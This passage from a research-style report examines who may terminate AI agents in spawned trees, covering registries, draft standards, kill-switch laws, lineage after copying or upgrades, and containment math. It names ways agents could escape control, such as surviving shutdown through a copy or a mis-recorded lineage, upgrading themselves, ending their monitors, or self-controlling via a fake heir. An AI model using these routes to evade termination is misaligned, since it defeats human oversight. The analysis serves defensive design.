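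If the service itself crashes, the agents must either stop or continue without it. Control Room makes them stop. That suits research jobs, but it would be harder to accept for agents that keep a hospital's booking system running.

### When holders disagree

Suppose B wants to stop E and D wants E to continue. Giving D a veto would achieve little under the any-ancestor rule, because B may also stop D. B could then end the whole branch, and the operator would lose D's work as well as E's. Letting any one ancestor stop an agent is simpler.

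D might then start a replacement for E with the same instructions. For B's decision to last, the harness has to block the replacement too. It can recognise an identical prompt but may miss a reworded one, so B may have to suspend D's permission to spawn agents until the two have resolved their disagreement.

People can also disagree about who should shut agents down. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer (CIO) should shut down AI in software the customer has bought. The vendor may know about a fault in the model that no single customer can see, while the CIO knows which services would fail if the agents stopped. The vendor can withdraw the model from all its customers, and the CIO can end the agents in one company. Each should be able to stop the part they control without the other's consent.

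### When the target monitors the holder

Suppose D's job is to check B's work for security faults. Under the direct-parent or any-ancestor rule, B may terminate D as soon as D finds a fault. The root rule takes that power away from B, but A could still terminate a monitor that was checking A.

The remedy is to keep a monitor out of the lineage of the agents it checks. The operator can start it as a separate root, so that neither A nor any of A's descendants is its ancestor. Making the monitor a sibling of B is weaker, because A could still end it. It also relies on the software to stop B from ending the monitor, and Cai and colleagues found a framework in which a sub-agent could end a sibling it had no authority over.

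Human holders need the same separation. If an agent checks whether the operator's staff misuse customer data, those staff shouldn't be able to switch it off. A company could instead let its audit department hold the right to terminate.

### Permission to end named agents

A general kill permission allows an agent to issue stop commands but doesn't limit whose work it may stop. Cai and colleagues propose a permission that names its target. D would hold kill(E), which is of no use against B or C. The central registry described earlier keeps the permissions outside the agents, and the check works as follows:

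1. When D starts E, the registry records D as E's parent.
2. When any agent tries to stop another, a separate program intercepts the request before it takes effect.
3. The program asks the registry whether this agent may stop this target.
4. The stop goes ahead only if the registry approves it.

The decision doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If C reads a convincing but false message that B is dangerous and tries to end B, the registry rejects the request because C isn't B's parent. It would also reject the request if C had made a mistake.

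Cai and colleagues fix each agent's permissions when it starts, so that nobody can widen them later. This creates a problem because D has no children when it starts, so nobody can yet write E's name into D's permissions. Their enforcement rule also checks the parent-child connection when an agent makes a request, which suggests a solution. D could start with a general permission to stop its children, and the registry could look up who those children are each time. For the any-ancestor rule, the registry would look for a chain of spawnings from the requester to the target instead of a single step.

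Named targets also make exceptions easy. An operator could let B stop E but not D, if D is the agent checking B's work.

The registry can't check whether a permitted stop is a good idea, so it will still let D end E if an attacker controls D. The check also has to cover every way one agent could stop another, including kill signals sent from the command line. Unix normally lets a process signal only processes that belong to the same user, so the operator can block these signals by giving each agent its own user account without administrator rights.

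### Combining agents and people

Speed is a strong argument for giving ancestors the right. The workers in Deochake's test made about four tool calls a second after their orchestrator stopped, so a person who took ten minutes to respond would be too late to stop more than 2,000 calls. An ancestor can respond in seconds. It also has information that a person would have to look up, such as whether another agent has already found the answer that E is looking for.

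One argument for giving people the right to terminate is that it would be unreasonable to hold an operator responsible for a system it couldn't stop. People are also more independent than a parent agent, which may need its child's result to complete its own task and may have read the same misleading text. But people aren't fully independent either, since a manager with a deadline may also be tempted to leave a harmful agent running.

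In a combined system, ancestors routinely stop the agents below them, and people can stop any agent in the tree. For a person's stop to be final, no agent may block it, restart the stopped agent or start a replacement for the same job. Claude Code already applies part of this rule, because a message from an agent can't restart a subagent that the user has stopped.

People also need a way to protect an agent from its ancestors. Suppose the operator has told E to finish a job and its ancestor D tells it to stop. If the operator has marked E as protected, the registry rejects D's request. If not, E stops, and the operator can start it again. Stopping is the better default when a pause does little harm, but the operator should protect agents whose work is dangerous to interrupt, such as one halfway through moving a database.

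People can use their right to terminate an agent effectively only if they know that something is wrong. In an interview with IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommended giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions for its specific task. Separate identities let people see which agent did what and cut off one agent without locking out its user. Sherlock also recommended credentials that expire after a set time, which end an agent's access even when everyone with the right to terminate it is busy.

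### The AITLP draft

*Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) is one attempt to write such rules into a technical standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Larsson, an engineer at the Swedish company Agentflow, submitted it as an individual. The proposal is detailed, but it has no official standing, and no IETF working group had adopted it. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one was due to expire on 5 October 2026.

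The draft ranks agents as partners, seniors, associates and interns, and allows partners to create and terminate agents. It also requires an agent to begin retiring when it receives a termination instruction from its principal, or from a supervising agent with the `can_terminate_agents` setting. The principal is the person or agent that issued the agent's certificate and is responsible for its behaviour. The right to terminate therefore depends on rank and supervision, which may not match ancestry. If D started E but E reports to C, then C, rather than D, could have the right to stop E.

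Retirement is too slow for an emergency. The agent stops accepting tasks, takes up to five minutes to finish its current ones, writes a "testament" of what it has learned for its successor, and revokes its own certificate. This is a good way to shut down an agent that works properly, but it gives a harmful one up to five more minutes to act and relies on its cooperation.

In emergencies, the draft requires the system to suspend an agent without waiting for anyone's approval. This happens when two or more of five warning signs, such as rapid spending and attempts to use forbidden tools, occur within 60 seconds. The agent can resume only after its principal authorises it, and the record of that authorisation must identify a human. An independent service makes the emergency stop and a person takes part in the restart, much as in the combined arrangement above.

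A separate rule covers unresponsive agents. Each agent must answer a health check within 30 seconds by default. If it doesn't, its supervisor or principal must treat it as failed and begin recovery or termination. However, a supervisor that is itself busy or dead can't apply this rule.

Decisions above a set level of impact require two authorisations from different branches of the hierarchy. If nobody responds in time, the request goes to a higher authority, and silence never counts as approval. For terminations, this rule would stop one compromised branch from terminating an important agent. However, it doesn't fit a pure lineage right, because E's ancestors all lie on one branch and the second authorisation would have to come from an agent such as C, which has no right over E. If E were doing harm, the delay would also give it more time to continue.

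Larsson states that humans keep ultimate authority at every layer and requires human approval for consequential actions by high-risk agents. But the termination rule refers to the principal, which can be another agent. An engineer who wants people to be able to stop any agent would have to provide for that explicitly.

### Clauses drafted by AI agents

In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), AI agents drafted constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents and mostly left open who should hold the right to terminate. In each session, a single model played six or seven characters, including an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian and an expert on digital rights. The characters made proposals, debated them and voted, and a neutral Secretary combined their contributions. Half the sessions added an adversary called the Hegemon. Models from six families produced 40 constitutions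 with 627 clauses in total.

Termination was the most widely regulated act, with 86 clauses in 38 of the 40 sessions. Only 18 of those clauses, in 14 sessions, specify who may terminate an agent; the other 24 sessions left this open. Twenty-seven clauses require due process or a judicial procedure without naming anyone to decide the case. Only 17 clauses include a concrete procedural step, and constitutions from just ten sessions offer a remedy such as reinstatement or compensation.

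Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the models used the language of human rights without the institutions that make those rights work. Anyone who uses a model to draft a termination policy should therefore check that it specifies who holds the right, what test must be met to use it, and how a decision can be challenged.

The results are not evidence that AI agents want protection from termination or would resist it. Ricaud and Galushko link the protection against arbitrary termination to the task prompt, and the set-up treated humans as visitors to a virtual world owned by AI. They also acknowledge that the debate format may have left little room for procedural detail. Speaking order also influenced the content. The digital rights expert, whose file came first alphabetically, always made the first proposal, and it supplied 36% of the clauses whose origin the researchers could trace, more than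 twice the share of any other character.

The study also can't show which holder would work best, since no agent in it had to apply a clause to a real termination.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't mention agents that start other agents, but if a whole tree of agents forms one high-risk system, a stop that left sub-agents running would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for a safe halt. In the AITLP draft, Larsson claims that its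 approval process satisfies Article 14.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The most detailed proposal in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after finding that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction,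 and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

The company would carry out the order itself. The government would get no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to comply in the meantime or face a fine of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records as evidence.

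The bill covers systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, but only if the company offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Most operators of agent trees would not be covered, though the company that supplies their model might be.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to autonomous "agentic" systems, but the bill's text doesn't mention spawned agents, sub-agents or copies. A company could comply by shutting down a model for everyone or by suspending an account. It wouldn't need to record which agent started which, or be able to shut down only one agent and its descendants.

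A quick vote on the bill was unlikely. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House was about to break until after the midterm elections.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also make companies responsible for using the kill switch. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul argued that such a broad requirement could affect ordinary uses of AI, such as medical software. His objection blocked the request, but the Senate did not reject the bill itself. Kennedy described the requirement as a kill switch for every advanced model sold in the country, which is different from stopping one agent and its descendants.

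California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order, announced on 18 September, that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November 2026 to study the idea and recommend changes to state law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order doesn't require companies to install a switch. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), published five days later, refers to "advancing creation" of one. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

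Press accounts of the California order describe a switch for whole models and don't mention spawned agents. But the order also calls for ways to expand the list of incidents that companies must report to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Depending on the wording, the expanded list could cover a sub-agent that kept running after its operator tried to stop it.

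The proposal closest to a lineage record is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. When WLRN described the plan a week later, nobody had formally introduced it.

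## What happens to the right when an agent is copied, replaced or reassigned?

An agent's ancestors determine which agents may stop it. A record of which agent started which is enough to identify them if every agent is new, keeps its parent and runs until it stops. But people and agents also copy agents, upgrade them, restore them from backups, merge them and move them to other parents. After each of these changes, the operator has to decide which agents count as the agent's ancestors.

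### Why ancestry becomes ambiguous

In the tree used earlier, A started B and C, B started D, and D started E. Suppose a copy of D, called D2, starts running. D2 could count as D's child, because it came from D, or as D's sibling, because it does the job that B gave to D. If someone outside the tree made the copy, it might belong to another tree. Under the any-ancestor rule, A and B may stop D2 whether it is D's child or sibling, but D may stop it only if it is D's child. If D2 belongs to another tree, none of them may stop it.

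E's position is also unclear. D2 has D's memory of starting E, so it may act as if it were E's parent.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article on liability for AI agents, shows that what counts as a shutdown is similarly uncertain. If all running instances of a model shared the same goals, ending one conversation would leave an agent with those goals running elsewhere. If each instance has its own goal, taken from its user's request, ending the conversation ends that agent. If the right applies to single instances, as assumed so far, B can stop D without settling this question. But D2 would keep running, and B would need a right over D2 as well to stop it.

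*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a long-lived agent by its identity, its memory and its "body", which includes its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness and computer can all change without creating a new agent, so D is still D after it moves to another server and another model. Running the same saved state twice produces two replicas with a shared history, while a copy under separate control is a new agent. An identifier can't distinguish these cases, because if someone copies D's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same one.

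### Identical code, different authority

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that edit their own software and hand over to the new version. The protocol tracks authority separately from code. It records each version that receives authority, called a generation, in a ledger that the agents can't edit. A program called a broker checks the ledger before it allows a protected action, such as a payment.

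The protocol determines which agents may act, so an operator could use it to enforce an agent's right to stop its descendants. The protocol doesn't itself grant that right.

Two generations with identical code are still different authorised agents. The ledger calculates each generation's identifier from its code and settings, its parent, its full list of ancestors, the original grant of authority and a sequence number that it never reuses. If authority belonged to the code, every copy would have it, including a second copy running at the same time, a copy running under a different grant, and a copy started after someone had withdrawn the code's authority.

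Zhu and Wang therefore distinguish an agent's provenance, which is where its code or data came from, from its authorisation parent, which is the generation that passed authority to it. Suppose an engineer copies D's code to make a new agent, G, which works for C with permissions from C. G's provenance is D, but its authorisation parent is C. If the termination right follows authority, C and A may stop G, while B and D may not. This rule is sensible because G can misuse C's permissions but has none of D's. Provenance still helps an investigator find every agent that contains D's faulty code.

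### How a budget of 100 becomes 200

Copying an agent can multiply its authority. In Zhu and Wang's example, a generation that may spend at most 100 units on payments produces two successors. If both inherit the full budget, each passes a check that compares it only with its predecessor, but together they can spend 200 units.

The protocol divides the budget instead. For illustration, suppose the original generation, g₀, gives 60 units to g₁ and 40 to g₂, and retires at the same moment. The ledger checks the two successors together, using the condition

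units already spent + units still available to all active generations ≤ original grant

If g₁ spends 20 of its 60 units and then gives 25 and 15 to two successors, the handover is valid because these amounts and the 40 units from the other share of the first split add up to 20 + 25 + 15 + 40 = 100. If g₀ had spent 25 units before the first split, only 75 would remain, and the ledger would reject a division into 60 and 40.

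Permissions can also combine in harmful ways. If one successor is allowed to read confidential data and another is allowed to send messages outside the company, they could together leak that data, even though nobody authorised any agent to do so. The protocol therefore requires each complete action to fall within a single generation's authority. In the prototype, only one active generation at a time can hold each permission.

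The same rule could apply to the termination right. If D may stop E and D splits into two successors, giving both the right would let two agents end E's work. Under the prototype's rule, only one successor could receive it, and the operator should choose the one that takes over supervising E.

### Retiring an ancestor and cutting its lineage

An ancestor may lose its authority because it has finished its work or because it has gone wrong, and the two cases should affect its descendants differently. When a generation retires normally, the ledger marks it as "fenced", which means it can't act again but its successors keep the authority it gave them. When an ancestor has gone wrong, a lineage cut permanently records that its authority is void, which also voids every permission derived from it.

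The ledger gives each generation its own mark and all its parent's marks. The broker refuses a protected action if any of the agent's marks is on the list of cuts. Suppose g₁ hands over to a single successor, g₃, instead of splitting. The active generations are then g₂ and g₃. The mark of the original grant is r.

| Active generation | Marks | After a cut of g₁ | After a cut of g₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
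| g₂ | r, g₀, g₂ | May act | May not act |
| g₃ | r, g₀, g₁, g₃ | May not act | May not act |

Nobody has to find g₃ or send it a message. If it is offline when the cut takes effect, the broker refuses its next request. Heartbeat credentials, by contrast, don't distinguish a parent that has finished from one that has gone wrong, because the heartbeats stop in both cases. Like other ways of revoking authority, a cut leaves g₃'s process running.

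To support a lineage-based right, Zhu and Wang's protocol would need a new operation that lets a parent keep part of its authority and remain above its child. In their design, a generation retires as soon as it has successors, so no active agent has a descendant. This doesn't fit an ordinary parent, which starts a helper and carries on working. An engineer could represent agent A's creation of agent B as a split into B and a new version of A, but those two would be siblings, so the new A would have no right over B.

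### Copies

If D copies itself through the harness, the harness can record the copy as D's child, like any other agent D starts. D, B and A may then stop it under the any-ancestor rule. In *L3M*, such a copy inherits the original's transcript up to a chosen point, but its permissions can't be wider than the original's. Because the transcript may include D's decision to start E, the harness should rely on the lineage record rather than the copy's memory when the copy tries to stop E.

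An error in the record could help D avoid termination. Suppose the harness wrongly records the copy as D's sibling. B can still stop the copy, but if B orders the harness to stop D and all its descendants, the order won't cover the copy, which can then continue D's work.

A copy made by an outsider has different ancestors from the original. If another company obtains D's files and runs them on its own servers with its own credentials, B and A have no right to stop that copy, although it has D's code and memories. That company is responsible for the copy.

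If the outsider has also copied D's credentials, the copy can use authority that D's operator granted. The operator then has good reason to cut off the copy, but it has the same identifier as D. A service that checks only the identifier can't tell them apart, and blocking the identifier would stop D too. Zhao and Zhao say their protocol can't control such copies. To stop them, services must reject the old credentials, or an external authority must decide which copy may act.

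### Upgrades

When D's model or code changes, its ancestors should keep the right to stop it. Otherwise, D could escape their control by upgrading itself. Zhao and Zhao treat D as the same agent after it moves to a new model, so the lineage record can stay the same. Zhu and Wang treat the new version as a new generation whose parent is the old one, so it keeps all the old version's ancestors.

The two approaches give different results for D's children. If the upgraded D keeps its identity, it is still E's parent. If it counts as a new generation, it and E are both children of the old D, and siblings have no right to stop each other. To give the new version that right, the operator would have to record it as E's parent as part of the upgrade. Until then, A and B could stop E but the new version could not.

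Another danger is that the old and new versions run at the same time. Zhao and Zhao's procedure first stops the old version from taking new work and revokes its authority. It then saves the agent's state, checks it, installs it in the new location, and activates the new version only after a further check. In one trial, an agent moved from a laptop to a desktop computer and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory and 22 task records survived. In another trial, agents moved from Codex to a system called Muse and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, and attempts to restart the retired copies failed.

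The Muse trials used simple arithmetic tasks under an operator's supervision, so they are evidence that the record-keeping works but not that it is safe to leave unattended. If a move fails, the operator can reactivate the old version after confirming that the new one isn't running, but the software doesn't check this independently. If the operator is wrong, two versions of D would have the same claim to be E's parent, and one could stop E while the other was waiting for E's result.

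### Restored backups

Suppose the operator backs up D on Monday, B withdraws D's authority on Tuesday, and someone restores the backup on Wednesday. If the backup includes Monday's permissions, D regains the authority B withdrew. A restored agent can also repeat actions it had already taken. In tests with Claude Code, *ACRFence* (2026) found that the agent duplicated an irreversible action in all ten trials with a restoration and in none of the ten without one.

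In Zhu and Wang's protocol, restoring old code creates a new generation. Its parent is the generation that was active just before the restoration, so the existing ancestors keep their place above it. The new generation needs fresh approval and can't recover any budget the lineage has already used. In one test, a lineage had used 90 of its 100 tokens, and the ledger limited its successor to the remaining ten. If someone has cut the lineage, an ordinary restoration can't bring back its authority.

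When an agent is rewound to resume from an earlier turn in its log, *L3M* treats it as the same agent. Its ancestors keep the right to shut it down in this design too, because its place in the tree doesn't change.

Other systems also separate an agent's saved state from its current authority. When *Agent libOS* (2026) starts a new branch from a saved state, it assigns new process identities and removes any permissions revoked since the save. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) requires a restored agent to process the recorded events since its backup before it regains its authority. In the example, D would have to process Tuesday's withdrawal before acting on Wednesday.

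Restoring a parent from a backup can also erase its memory of its children. If B's backup was made before it started D, B should keep the right to shut D down, and the harness should tell B that D exists. The lineage record must not be rolled back with B, because D would then have no recorded ancestors and any cuts made since the backup would disappear.

### Mergers and agents with several parents

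A merger combines the code, memories or skills of two agents into one. Suppose an engineer merges C and D into a new agent, M. A was an ancestor of both, so it should keep the right, but B was an ancestor of D only. The operator could let any ancestor of either agent stop M. This makes a dangerous M easier to stop, but it also lets B end work that C had been doing. The operator could instead require the ancestors on both sides to agree, but then B could block a necessary stop.

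Zhu and Wang avoid the question by excluding mergers and giving every generation exactly one authorisation parent. M could reuse code from both agents but would have to take its authority from one of them or from a new grant. If it took its authority from C, A would keep the right and B would lose it.

This makes it important to record the correct parent. Suppose the operator cuts D's lineage because D's memory contains a harmful instruction. If M takes its authority from D but the record names only C, the cut misses M. Even if the record is correct and M has none of D's permissions, M may have copied the harmful instruction. The cut applies only to agents that take their authority from D, so someone also has to inspect the material M took from D.

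Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, does allow several parents. (This is not the Yang who studied peer-preservation.) The July 2026 paper comes from an author at the company NextGen PlatformAI and describes a design without an implementation. An owner can combine skills, prompts and tools from two or more agents into a child with a new identity. The child starts with only those permissions that both parents have and the owner approves:

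P_child ⊆ P_A ∩ P_B ∩ P_owner

If one parent can read files and send email, and the other can read files and make payments, the child can at most read files. This prevents the child from combining its parents' powers to do something neither could do alone.

A child agent's owner controls it. Yang's "main" lineage is a widely used series of releases, like the stable version of a program, and main status brings "discoverability, not control over descendants". This protects owners from interference by the original agent's publisher, but a publisher who discovers a dangerous fault can't stop agents derived from the original and has to persuade each owner to act. Yang's argument applies to software that different people own, so it is a weaker objection to letting a parent stop a helper it started for its own task.

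A merger can also end the agents being merged. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a hypothetical AI that divides into a thousand copies on Tuesday and recombines on Wednesday. Some copies might prefer to remain separate, and for them a forced merger might resemble a death sentence. Whether or not the copies have interests that matter morally, the merger ends a thousand instances. Whoever orders it should therefore need the right to terminate every one of them.

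### Moving an agent to a new parent

Changing an agent's recorded parent changes which agents have the right to terminate it. Suppose the operator moves D from B to C. D's ancestors were A and B, and are now A and C. E moves with D, so under the any-ancestor rule B loses the right to stop D and E, and C gains it. A keeps its right to stop both.

The power to change an agent's parent is therefore as dangerous as the power to terminate the agent. If C could adopt any agent without approval, it could stop any agent by adopting it first. If D could choose its own parent, it could choose one that never stops its children. And if B could transfer D to another parent, B could get rid of a misbehaving child without dealing with the problem.

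The operator should approve each move. For routine changes, it could delegate approval to an agent above both the old and the new parent, such as A, which gains no new power from the move. The new parent should confirm that it can supervise the child. In hyperhive, the operator decides on moves, but for now a move changes only the record. Most new parents can't yet see the files of the agents they receive, so C would be responsible for D without being able to inspect its work.

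The move also leaves D's existing permissions as they were. An example in *ResidualAuth* (2026) shows why this matters. An administrator gives a manager permission to post in a channel and to pass that permission on, and the manager passes it to an agent. The agent then receives the same permission a second time, either directly from the administrator or again from the manager. The agent can post in both cases, but if the administrator later revokes the manager's permission, the agent can still post only if the second grant came from the administrator.

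D is in a similar position after its move from B to C. If its permissions came from B, cutting B's lineage would disable D, even though B is no longer its parent. To complete the move, the operator should issue new permissions through C and withdraw those issued through B.

B might also order D to stop while the move is in progress. If one ledger handles both requests, it can process them in order, so either D stops before the move or B has already lost the right and C must decide. If two machines hold different versions of the record, each could reject a valid order, because the machine with the new record would refuse B and the machine with the old record would refuse C.

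### Starting again under an independent root

Sometimes an agent should leave its old lineage completely. Another organisation may have taken it over, or a cut may have disabled a useful agent along with a harmful ancestor. Zhu and Wang call this an independent re-root. Deleting the old parent's name from the record isn't enough. The ledger requires all of the following:

- a new grant of authority that doesn't derive from the old lineage, from an issuer independent of whoever proposes the change
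- evidence from an independent certifier that the agent is acceptable
- a new identifier with no parent and no marks from cut ancestors
- a budget within both the new grant and the permanent limit for the whole population
- no active agents left in that population when the change takes place

The old ancestors lose any termination right that depended on lineage. The list of cuts and the population's limit stay in force, so an operator can't use a new root to erase a cut or give the population more authority.

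The last condition prevents the old and new grants from being active together, but it makes the procedure disruptive. To rescue one useful agent from a population of 100, the operator must first make sure the other 99 are inactive. That may be a lot of disruption just to correct a mistaken cut, which is a good reason to make cuts as low in the tree as possible.

### Tests and limits of the protocol

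Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. They ran every case through two command interfaces, and all 64 replays gave the expected result. A separate checking program accepted the records of these runs. It also rejected all 28 records that the researchers had altered, even though they had recalculated the checksums to match.

In another test, the program was killed at 16 points during a handover. It always recovered to a complete state, 12 times to the one before the handover and four times to the one after it. It never left both versions active or both inactive.

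The ledger helps in cases that simpler rules get wrong. A rule that checks each new generation only against a fixed limit was right in 29 of the 32 cases. Its three failures involved a duplicated budget and authority inherited from an ancestor, the situations that matter most for copies and cuts. A rule that rejects any change to the code was right in only 18 cases because it also refused every harmless upgrade. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote simplified versions of the competing rules themselves, so these scores don't predict how often each rule would fail in practice.

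They also connected the prototype to Enoch, the public agent software that Zhao and Zhao use, and to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a public system designed to let agents rewrite themselves repeatedly. In both systems, the old version lost its access after the handover, but the Darwin Gödel Machine test used a single edit that the researchers had written in advance.

The protocol's guarantees depend on conditions that a real deployment may not meet. Every relevant action has to pass through a broker, so an agent with a password for an unmonitored service can keep using that service after a cut. The ledger also has to contain every descendant with its correct ancestry. The prototype doesn't verify signatures or confirm who is sending a command, so an attacker who could imitate the operator might cut a healthy lineage or approve a new root for a harmful agent.

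### Agents whose owner has died

Most of these changes need an operator who can approve them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that have lost their operators. It is a design fiction, a work that explores a possible future through an invented object, here a technical standard dated 20 February 2035. The agents run on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers maintain and that no single party can switch off. Each agent pays for its own computing from a digital wallet, so it can keep running after its owner dies or loses the keys. It freezes when its money runs out, but anyone can revive it by sending more.

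If the owner of a tree of agents dies, nobody with recognised authority can stop the root agent, A. A can still stop B, C and their descendants. If A has also ended, nobody with recognised authority can stop B or C either.

Hu and Fangting's imaginary standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the heir may claim the agent. If nobody claims it in time, verified humans listed on a register vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common body. Applying these rules to a root agent would give a new person the right to stop the whole tree without changing any parent-child links inside it.

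The paper also describes ways to defeat its own standard. Someone has to declare the owner dead, and a false declaration would transfer a living person's agents to a thief. Suppressing a true declaration would leave the agents working for whoever had the keys. Automatic inheritance could give someone a reason to kill the owner. Requiring several witnesses and a waiting period in which the owner can object would make theft harder. But an agent might still acquire a fake human identity and name it as the heir. The records would then show a human owner even though the agent controlled itself.

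ERC-7878, an Ethereum standard, lets people leave digital tokens to an heir, with named executors and a waiting period after a death is announced. Unlike a token, an agent can keep trading and starting other agents during that period. A successor would therefore want the agent suspended until the transfer was complete, but this may be impossible on a blockchain designed to prevent interference.

If an operator dies, its agents are easier to stop on ordinary servers, where the hosting company can suspend the account. *How to Count AIs* points out that the person responsible for an agent may also be in another jurisdiction, unable to pay for the damage or hard to find. Before the root agent starts any others, its operator can give a second person the right and the means to stop it in case the operator becomes unavailable.

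## Can the right contain a population that grows quickly or escapes?

A lineage-based termination right can contain a growing population of agents only if the holders can find and stop their descendants faster than new ones start. A few missed agents may be enough to restart the growth. The right is no help against a group of agents without a common ancestor, which is probably what attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It is also little help against a copy running on somebody else's computer.

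### How a few missed agents become many

The calculations in this part are illustrations with invented numbers. Suppose an operator shuts down N agents and misses each one independently with probability q. The chance of stopping them all is

(1 − q)^N

With 1,200 agents and q = 0.1%, the chance of missing none is about 30%. For a 99% chance, the operator could miss no more than about one agent in 120,000.

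A survivor that finishes its task and ends does limited damage, but one that can spawn may rebuild the whole population. Suppose the population doubles every hour, and each sweep (an attempt to stop every agent) misses 1%. If sweeps are t hours apart, the population shrinks from one to the next only if

0.01 × 2^t < 1

so t must be less than about 6.6 hours. A sweep of 1,200 agents leaves 12. Six hours later there are 768, which is progress, but after seven hours there are 1,536. In general, the sweeps must come less than about 6.6 doubling times apart. Greater accuracy extends this limit surprisingly little. If each sweep missed only 0.1%, the limit would rise to ten doubling times.

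Ancestors don't have to wait for a sweep, because they can stop agents one at a time while others are still spawning. Mathematicians model this as a birth-death process. Each agent spawns at an average rate λ, and the holders stop each agent at an average rate μ. Let p be the chance that one agent's lineage eventually dies out. The next event is either a stop, which ends the lineage, or a spawning, after which two lineages have to die out:

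p = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × p²

When λ is greater than μ, the relevant solution is p = μ/λ, so the lineages of n survivors all die out with probability (μ/λ)^n. If agents spawn twice as fast as the holders stop them, a single survivor's lineage dies out half the time, but the lineages of ten survivors all die out only about 0.1% of the time. If λ is just 10% above μ, ten survivors' lineages all die out about 39% of the time. If λ is no greater than μ, every lineage is certain to die out.

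This model assumes that the capacity to stop agents grows with the population, but a human operator's capacity doesn't. If each agent spawns twice an hour, a person who can stop 60 agents an hour can keep up with a population of at most 30. Under a lineage right, every new parent gains the right to stop the agents it created, so the capacity to stop agents can grow as fast as the population. This is a good reason to give the right to agents, provided the parents aren't the ones creating too many agents.

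### Quotas, depth limits and expiry dates

An operator can also reduce spawning. The table shows how different limits affect ten surviving agents that each spawn twice an hour on average, when the holders stop each agent after an average of one hour.

| Limit | Average number of children per agent | Chance that ten survivors die out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.1% |
| Each agent expires after 60 minutes | 1.26 | 3% |
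| Each agent may have two children | 1.11 | 6% |
| Each agent expires after 40 minutes | 0.97 | 100% |
| Each agent may have one child | 0.67 | 100% |
| Only two more layers of agents | 2, then 0 in the last layer | 100% |

The population is certain to die out if agents have no more than one child each on average. A limit that leaves the average slightly above one slows the growth but usually doesn't end it. Even when the population is certain to die out, it can take a long time. With a 40-minute expiry, the ten survivors and their descendants would total about 370 agents on average before the last one stopped, compared with 70 under the depth limit and 30 under the one-child quota.

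A depth limit works even if the holders of the right are slow to act, because agents in the last layer can't spawn others. But if an agent starts a new root, for example through a task scheduler, the count of layers starts over.

Expiry works better if children inherit their parent's deadline instead of getting a new one. If the root expires at 6 p.m. and no child may have a later deadline, the whole tree ends by 6 p.m., including agents nobody knew about. Long jobs would then need someone to renew the root's deadline. The harness or a credential service has to enforce the deadline, since an agent that controls its own timer can change it.

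### Why missed agents come in groups

In practice, failures to stop agents are rarely independent. Suppose the 1,200 agents run on 12 machines, 100 on each, and the operator has a 0.1% chance of failing to reach each machine. The average number of survivors is still 1.2, but the chance of stopping every agent is 98.8%, up from 30% when agents fail to stop independently. Otherwise, at least 100 agents survive together. With λ = 2μ, the lineage of a single survivor dies out half the time, while the lineages of 100 survivors almost never all die out. An operator who looks only at the 98.8% could therefore underestimate the danger.

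Repeating a sweep also helps less than it would if misses were random. Two sweeps in quick succession that each missed a random 1% of agents would together miss only 0.01%. But the first sweep usually misses an agent for a reason, perhaps because the agent isn't on the list, and a second sweep with the same list will miss it again. The second sweep needs a different source of information, such as records of which programs are calling the model.

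### The Hugging Face incident

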